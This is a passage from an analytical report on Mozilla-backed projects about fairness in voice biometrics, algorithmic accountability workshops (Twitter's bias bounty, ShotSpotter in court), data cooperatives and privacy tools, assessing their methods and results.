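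British women and Indian men both had more false acceptances and fewer false rejections, which suggests that the common threshold was too low for them. Hutiri and Ding suggest setting thresholds for subgroups or individuals, and report that every subgroup would do better with its own threshold, women more so than men. But a subgroup's own threshold is by definition the one with the lowest cost on the test data, so no group could have done worse. The extra benefit for women also depends heavily on five Italian women. On average, women's costs with the common threshold were 1.37 times their costs with their subgroups' own thresholds, but 1.20 times without the Italians. For men the ratio was 1.09. To know the real gain, a developer would have to choose thresholds on one set of recordings and test them on another. Hutiri and Ding also note that a system usually doesn't know which group a speaker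 belongs to.

The smaller model, which has 1.4 million parameters compared with the larger one's 8 million, is faster and better suited to phones. It was less accurate overall, but not consistently less fair. The ratio for Indian women rose to 3.29, while the ratios for ten of the 18 subgroups fell. A developer who shrinks a model to fit on a device would therefore have to test it again.

### How far to trust the results

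The dataset's labels are crude. Its makers took nationality from citizenship on Wikipedia and used it as a proxy for accent. But Indian citizens, for example, speak many languages, and the dataset does not record which one a speaker is using. It has only two gender labels, and it is unclear how its makers assigned them.

Celebrities are also an unusual population. The dataset's makers began with names that people often searched for and kept a clip only if face recognition software confirmed who was speaking. Errors in face recognition may therefore have affected whose voices are in the dataset.

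Hutiri and Ding tested two academic models from around 2020 and no commercial products. Their ratios are good evidence that a standard benchmark can hide large differences between groups, but they are not estimates of those differences in the systems that banks use today. The paper gives no margins of error for the ratios, and these would be wide for the small groups.

In *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets*, Hutiri, Gorce and Ding (2022) built several test sets from the same speakers, changing only the random pairing of recordings. With 50 pairs of different speakers for each Canadian speaker, the cost was 30% higher in the worst set than in the best. They therefore recommend at least 500 such pairs per speaker. By that standard, a ratio of 1.15 for 12 Australian women is weak evidence of a difference.

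Hutiri and colleagues also built a stricter test with the same number of pairs for every speaker and no same-speaker pairs from a single recording, which are easy to match. When they set the threshold to give 1% false acceptances, false rejections rose from 5% in the old test to 15% in the new one. They attribute this to the harder pairs, but that can't be the whole explanation. Easy pairs made up at most 17% of any nationality's same-speaker pairs in the old test, so removing them at an unchanged threshold would have raised false rejections only to about 6%. The other changes, including a different choice of speakers and new pairs of different speakers, probably account for most of the increase.

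### What the working group contributed

The central research began before the working group. Hutiri told Hendrix that Fair EVA started at the end of 2020 and grew out of a prototype for one of the first studies in her doctorate. The SVEva Fair paper came out in July 2021, while Mozilla was still taking proposals for the second cohort, and already included the measures, a working Python library and the tests of both models. It lists a European Union project and a Delft University institute as funders.

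The FAccT paper credits only the European Union. Its subgroup ratios match those from 2021, so the main measurements also predate the cohort. The analysis was new. Hutiri and Ding traced seven kinds of bias through a system's development, from the choice of recordings to the system's use.

The group clearly gave the team an audience and a way to recruit volunteers. In March 2022, the team hosted a panel at the festival with Hutiri, Halsey Burgund, Johann Diedrick and Kathleen Siminyu. According to MozFest's *Fair Voice* (2022), the panel was planned for a virtual Finnish sauna, where anyone in the audience could take a free seat on the bench and join in. The team met weekly, welcomed newcomers, and wanted volunteers to expand a database about the technology and to help build and test the audit tool. No figures for attendance or recruits are known.

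One of the panel's facilitators is named only as "Lauriane". This may be Lauriane Gorce of Open North, who co-wrote the guidelines for test datasets published a month later. If so, the guidelines are the research most likely to have come out of the volunteer team, although Gorce may have met Hutiri some other way.

The project had received its Mozilla Technology Fund award by the time of the panel, and Hutiri told Hendrix that the money was for building out the project. While doing this, she found that many developers did not know what speaker recognition was and wanted proof of bias before they would test for it, so the team turned partly to research and public explanation.

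In May 2022, *Detecting and mitigating bias in voice activated technologies* (Hutiri, 2022) presented five strands of work: a Python library, evaluation guidelines, an audit of commercial products, multimedia for civil society, and a database for investigating bias. The team also planned a test dataset of recordings donated by Google Assistant users. A year later, Mozilla Foundation's *FairEVA's research reveals that dangerously few datasets are used in voice recognition* announced the library, an explanatory video and a review of the datasets that researchers use; the guidelines had already appeared. No results from the commercial audit or the donated recordings are known. The missing audit results matter more, because they could have shown whether the bias extends to products.

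The team reviewed about 700 papers from the previous ten years and found that researchers came to rely on VoxCeleb for both training and testing as they took up deep learning. The unevenness that Hutiri and Ding had found in VoxCeleb therefore matters more, because many research groups may be developing their systems against the same skewed test. Mozilla Foundation also states that the shortage of diverse test data carries over into products. That is plausible, but neither the review nor the FAccT study tested any products.

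### The software and its upkeep

The library, bt4vt, is free and open source, and its first version was the code for the FAccT study. Fair EVA's *Bias Tests for Voice Technologies (bt4vt)* explains how to use it. The user supplies one file of similarity scores with the correct answers and another with details of the speakers, such as gender and nationality. The library then calculates the ratio of each group's result to the average. It doesn't need access to the model, so a company could test a system it had bought if it had the scores and knew enough about the speakers.

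The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists SVEva Fair, but its description of the tool repeats the paper's abstract and is not evidence that anyone has used it. There is no known account of a company testing a product with SVEva Fair or bt4vt.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains bt4vt. The project page describes it as "under continuous development" and lists planned additions such as better plots and a generator for test datasets, but the statement is undated. By 2024, Hutiri had finished her doctorate and was working on ethical AI at Sony AI, according to the conference biography *Wiebke Hutiri*.

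By the November 2023 interview, Hutiri's view of the technology had changed. She told Hendrix that recent advances in voice cloning had made voice biometrics very insecure. The Fair EVA tests use recordings of real people, so they do not measure how well a system resists a synthetic copy of somebody's voice. Hutiri had not yet studied the effect of cloning, but she suspected it might reverse the pattern of risk, presumably because the voices best represented in training data would be the easiest to copy.

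## Accountability Case Labs and the projects on control of data

Fair EVA gave developers a way to measure bias, but nothing obliged a company to run the tests or act on a bad result. Borhane Blili-Hamelin founded and led Accountability Case Labs, a project in the civil society group of 2021–22 that dealt with such obligations. According to MozFest's *Insights from the Accountability Case Labs project* (2022), he has a doctorate in philosophy and had spent more than 12 years studying how people handled ethical and social problems in periods of rapid change, such as the industrial and political revolutions of the late 18th century.

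The project's working document, Accountability Case Labs' *Roadmap & Milestones*, names three problems:

- strategy gaps: people find it hard to connect the decisions in front of them with the larger aim of making AI accountable. An engineer who chooses what records a system keeps, for example, may not think of the court that will one day need them.
- expert silos: the work involves so many professions that they neither share what they know nor coordinate what they do.
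- translation: the professions lack a common language, so their conversations stay general. "Bias" can mean a systematic error to a statistician and unfair treatment to a lawyer.

The project's answer was a workshop in which people from different fields work through one real case. A case ties a broad question to a situation somebody can act on. Participants were supposed to build the case study together during the event, because Blili-Hamelin expected that working together would help them get past the boundaries between their fields more than hearing about each other's work would. He planned for 25 to 35 people at each event. Volunteers would also interview and survey practitioners to learn what each group needed.

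This is a reasonable theory, but people who sign up for a cross-disciplinary workshop are probably the least stuck in their own disciplines. A good session with them would be little evidence of whether the format can reach people who are more stuck.

### What counts as accountability

In 2021 the project used a definition from a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

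Blili-Hamelin's example is the board that reviews research on human subjects. Researchers must justify their plans by the board's ethical standards, and the board examines the plans and can stop the research. By the same definition, a company that publishes a long report about its algorithm is transparent, but it is not accountable unless somebody can question the report and impose consequences for a bad answer.

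In 2022 the project put first a looser definition of accountability, adapted from Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997): scrutinising or judging one another's actions in a way that has real consequences. It no longer includes a duty to explain, so it also covers outsiders who examine an algorithm without its maker's help, a difference that matters for the project's first case.

### The workshop on Twitter's bias bounty

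In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find security flaws in its software. In 2021 Twitter applied the idea to bias, offering prizes to people who found harms in its image-cropping algorithm. On 26 January 2022 Accountability Case Labs held a workshop on what such bounties mean for accountability. Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, who had written about the contest on Twitter's engineering blog, presented the case.

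A bounty falls short of Bovens's definition. Outsiders can study and judge the algorithm, but the company chooses which algorithm to open, writes the rules and decides what to do about the findings. The main consequence it can't control is bad publicity. A bounty comes closer to meeting the 2022 definition, if publicity counts as a real consequence.

The Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against harmful AI, published a report on bounties for algorithmic harms in the same month, with Twitter's contest as a case study. *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (Smith, 2022) recommends, among other things, better protection for outside researchers and a guarantee of some form of public disclosure. Both would strengthen the forum, since a company could not simply hide what outsiders found.

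The roadmap does not describe the January exercise, but it does show that the case came from the project's search for partners who wanted their own accountability problem and solution discussed. This is a practical way to get inside knowledge, but it favours cases that partners are happy to show. Interest in bounties continued. The US Department of Defense opened a bias bounty for large language models in January 2024, according to Akin's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), although nothing connects it with the workshop.

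### The workshop on ShotSpotter

The MozFest workshop on 8 March 2022 focused on a court, a forum with real power. Its case was a Frye motion against evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that police use to detect gunfire.

In *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, Max (2023) explains that microphones around a neighbourhood pick up sudden loud noises and send the recordings to the company, now called SoundThinking. An algorithm and human examiners assess whether a noise was gunfire, and the company alerts the police to the suspected location. By 2023 more than 150 US cities had the system, and prosecutors had used its results in over 200 criminal trials. Police departments still buy it. Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract in December 2026, according to *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026).

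Max objects that traffic and construction make similar noises, and that the company has never done the validation tests that would establish how often the method is wrong. Manual changes to the data add to the difficulty. The Boston Bar Association's *When Technology Testifies* mentions a SoundThinking manager's testimony that analysts make such changes.

Max also cites police departments whose officers found no evidence of gunfire in 89% of the investigations prompted by ShotSpotter alerts. The figure is troubling, but it isn't an error rate, because somebody can fire a gun without leaving evidence. Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, so he writes from the defence side. The lack of validation is the stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on how one interprets a failure to find evidence.

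In a Frye motion, a party asks the court to examine the science before a jury hears the evidence. The motion is named after *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 ruling that, as the Innocence Project explains, requires a scientific technique to be generally accepted among scientists. Some state courts still apply this test. Federal courts and many other states follow a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, *Daubert*, under which the judge assesses whether the expert evidence is relevant and reliable.

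The roadmap does not name the defendant in the workshop's case. It may have been Michael Williams, whom Chicago police arrested for murder. Max writes that no witness implicated Williams and no physical evidence or motive connected him with the killing. MacArthur Justice Center's *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021) shows that three community organisations supported his request for a Frye hearing. KTVZ's *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence* reports that Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case at the request of prosecutors, who said they had insufficient evidence. A dismissal for insufficient evidence does not settle whether the method is sound.

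In 2021, such a challenge led a Californian appeal court to overturn a conviction. Most of the defendant's 236-month sentence depended on the gun having been semi-automatic, and the only unambiguous evidence for this was a ShotSpotter recording. According to Justia's summary of *People v. Hardy*, the court overturned the conviction on that count because the trial judge had not held a hearing on the method's reliability before admitting the evidence. The trial court could reinstate the conviction if a hearing found the method reliable.

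The team built each workshop around one "action", a step that somebody had taken towards accountability, and asked participants from different fields to think it through. The team found the action in the ShotSpotter case hard to define and prepared the material itself. Tina Lassiter and Gina Helfrich led the session with Blili-Hamelin. The main theme was how to take algorithmic evidence to court, and a second was pseudo-science and the misuse of metrics. The roadmap gives no details of the exercise.

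The motion is a good choice for a mixed group because neither a lawyer nor a statistician can assess it alone. It is a less simple example of accountability than it looks, because the prosecutor, not the company that built the system, has to justify the evidence or lose it. The company is not on trial and is affected only if prosecutors or cities stop using its product.

Courts have since mostly accepted such evidence. A Florida appeals court did so in an opinion by Levine (2023), as did Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, where two justices voiced concern, according to PublicSource. *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (Hall, 2026) reported that the court was sharply divided in May 2026 when it upheld an arrest that followed a ShotSpotter alert.

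On 10 June 2022, four members of Accountability Case Labs ran a workshop at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, about the role of courts in accountability for algorithmic harms.

### Interviews, a survey and a second festival workshop

The project did its own research to find out why practitioners found accountability work so difficult. Volunteers finished a set of exploratory interviews in January 2022 and ran a survey in February on how practitioners in different roles saw the current state of algorithmic accountability and where they thought it needed to go. The team shared the results online and scheduled a meetup about them for 7 April. The roadmap does not include the findings or the number of participants.

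The research fed into a second workshop at MozFest, on 11 March, which Blili-Hamelin ran with Jillian Powers and Mrin Bhattacharya. According to MozFest's programme, participants were to write together and talk in small groups after a short presentation. The questions included what accountability is for, whom it affects, what tools are available and what makes the subject so disorienting. They could also discuss how to design workshops for their own communities and what the project should do next.

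The organisers told MozFest that they had run similar workshops for groups of three to 55 people. Attendance figures for this one are not known.

### Results against the project's own measures

The roadmap lists four measures of success. The table compares them with what the project had recorded by September 2022, the date of its last update.

| Measure | Recorded by September 2022 |
|---|---|
| Run several Case Labs events | Done: workshops in January, March and June |
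| Bring about collaboration across professions, among organisers and participants | 25 named contributors, but no record of their professions or of who attended |
| Other communities copy and adapt the process | No example recorded |
| Educators and other experts use the case study insights | No example recorded |

The project thus delivered what was within its control. It had planned two or three case events by March 2022 and held two, as well as the workshop on its research. It also attracted a respectable number of volunteers. Of the 25 listed contributors, 15 belonged to at least one of the teams that chose cases, designed events and did the research, and three, including Blili-Hamelin, belonged to all of them. The other ten may have done much less, since the list includes everyone who contributed "in any way".

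The two measures about use by others depended on written material, which the original plan had classed as nice to have. In September 2022 the project had just opened a website, which it called "quite barebones" and hoped to turn into a resource for people wanting to adapt its methods. The nearest thing to a manual was a toolkit for cross-disciplinary workshops that Blili-Hamelin and two colleagues wrote for Open Post Academics, a separate organisation he co-directed, and published in February 2022. In May, Accountability Case Labs announced plans to work with Mozilla on guidance about transparency for AI builders, but the roadmap does not include details of its contribution.

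None of the four measures would have shown whether the three problems had become smaller. To find out, the team would have needed to question participants before and after a workshop. A short questionnaire might have been enough, asking, for example, whether they could explain another profession's view of the case.

In its September update, Accountability Case Labs promised new workshops in autumn 2022, but no record of them has turned up. In December 2025 the roadmap still ended with that update. Volunteers ran the project and were still working out how to govern it in July 2022, so they may simply have run out of spare time. The project did continue for several months after its round in the working group ended.

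The working group deserves more credit for Accountability Case Labs than for Fair EVA, whose central research came before the group's involvement. Blili-Hamelin wrote his proposal in July 2021, while Mozilla was collecting proposals, and planned the project using a template from Mozilla's open leadership training. Temi Popo and Chad Sansing commented on the roadmap, and MozFest hosted two workshops for the project. Blili-Hamelin was also a wrangler, one of the volunteers who help shape the festival's programme, so he probably knew better than most project leads how to use the festival.

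### Black Communities – Data Cooperatives

A court or an auditor usually examines a system after its makers have gathered the data, but two other projects started with the data itself. MozFest's *On-Demand* says control of data matters because it can determine who is able to build AI and who profits from it.

A data cooperative is an organisation whose members pool their data and decide together who may use it and on what terms. The members own the organisation, so they share its income and findings. Delivery couriers, for example, could combine their job records to work out how much an app pays per hour in different parts of a city, which no courier could do from their own records alone.

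Mozilla said the Black Communities – Data Cooperatives project would help organisers and community leaders show people how their data was linked to the AI around them. It would also share ways to counter the harm that AI does in Black communities, including through educational technology. Despite the project's name, the description does not mention founding a cooperative, or whose data one would hold.

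It makes sense to begin with education, since few people will join an organisation to control data they don't know they are giving away. But the school or the software company often holds pupils' records, so even informed families would have little to pool in a school data cooperative unless they had a legal right to a copy.

Mozilla's list of sessions for the 2022 festival includes the project only as part of the joint demonstration event. Mozilla's records show no cooperative, guide or other finished output from the project.

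### The privacy-preserving browser

The browser project was part of the 2020–21 pilot. Maddie Shang of OpenMined, an open source community that builds privacy software, proposed it as an alternative to "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. In Mozilla's announcement, Shang asked whether giving people control of their data through the browser could lead to an economy that rewarded companies for better products and community well-being. The work would start with a "differentially private browser".

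A calculation is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a small, fixed factor, so the result reveals very little about that person. Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise, and more noise gives stronger privacy but less accurate results.

A browser could use this to report how many people visit a type of website without exposing any one person's visits. That would be useful, but differential privacy only limits what others can learn from a statistic. It doesn't let people decide who may use their data, give them a share of the profit, or stop a website from recording what they do there. Shang's larger aim would also have needed other tools, which the announcement does not name.

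Nothing in Mozilla's records indicates that the team built a prototype. The browser was missing from the demo session in March 2021, and a later Mozilla page omits it from a list of pilot projects "that were built". The list also omits PRESC, which had working code, so it is weak evidence on its own, but together with the missing demo it suggests that the browser did not get far.

### The Ecuador audit and the impact assessment guidance

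Two more projects in the civil society group were meant to give outsiders a part in judging AI systems. Community organisations were to help audit delivery services' algorithms in Ecuador, and the results were also meant to support workers' efforts to unionise. Mozilla invited people elsewhere to consider how such an audit might help workers where they lived.

Auditors without access to a company's software would probably have to rely on couriers' own records of the jobs and pay they were offered. The audit would then need couriers to pool their data, much as a cooperative would. A union could use the findings to question a company, but it would need bargaining power, a court or a regulator to impose the consequences that Bovens's definition requires.

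"Harnessing the civic voice in AI impact assessment" planned guidance on how outsiders could participate meaningfully in human rights impact assessments, which examine how a system may affect people's rights. According to the project's description, any AI system used in a community should have to undergo such an assessment. Taking part would let people question those responsible for a system. Whether this could change or stop the system would depend on who made the final decision, which the published plan does not cover.

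Like the data cooperatives project, the Ecuador audit project and the guidance project did not have their own sessions at the 2022 festival. Mozilla's records don't include any audit results or the text of the guidance, although either team may have published its work elsewhere.
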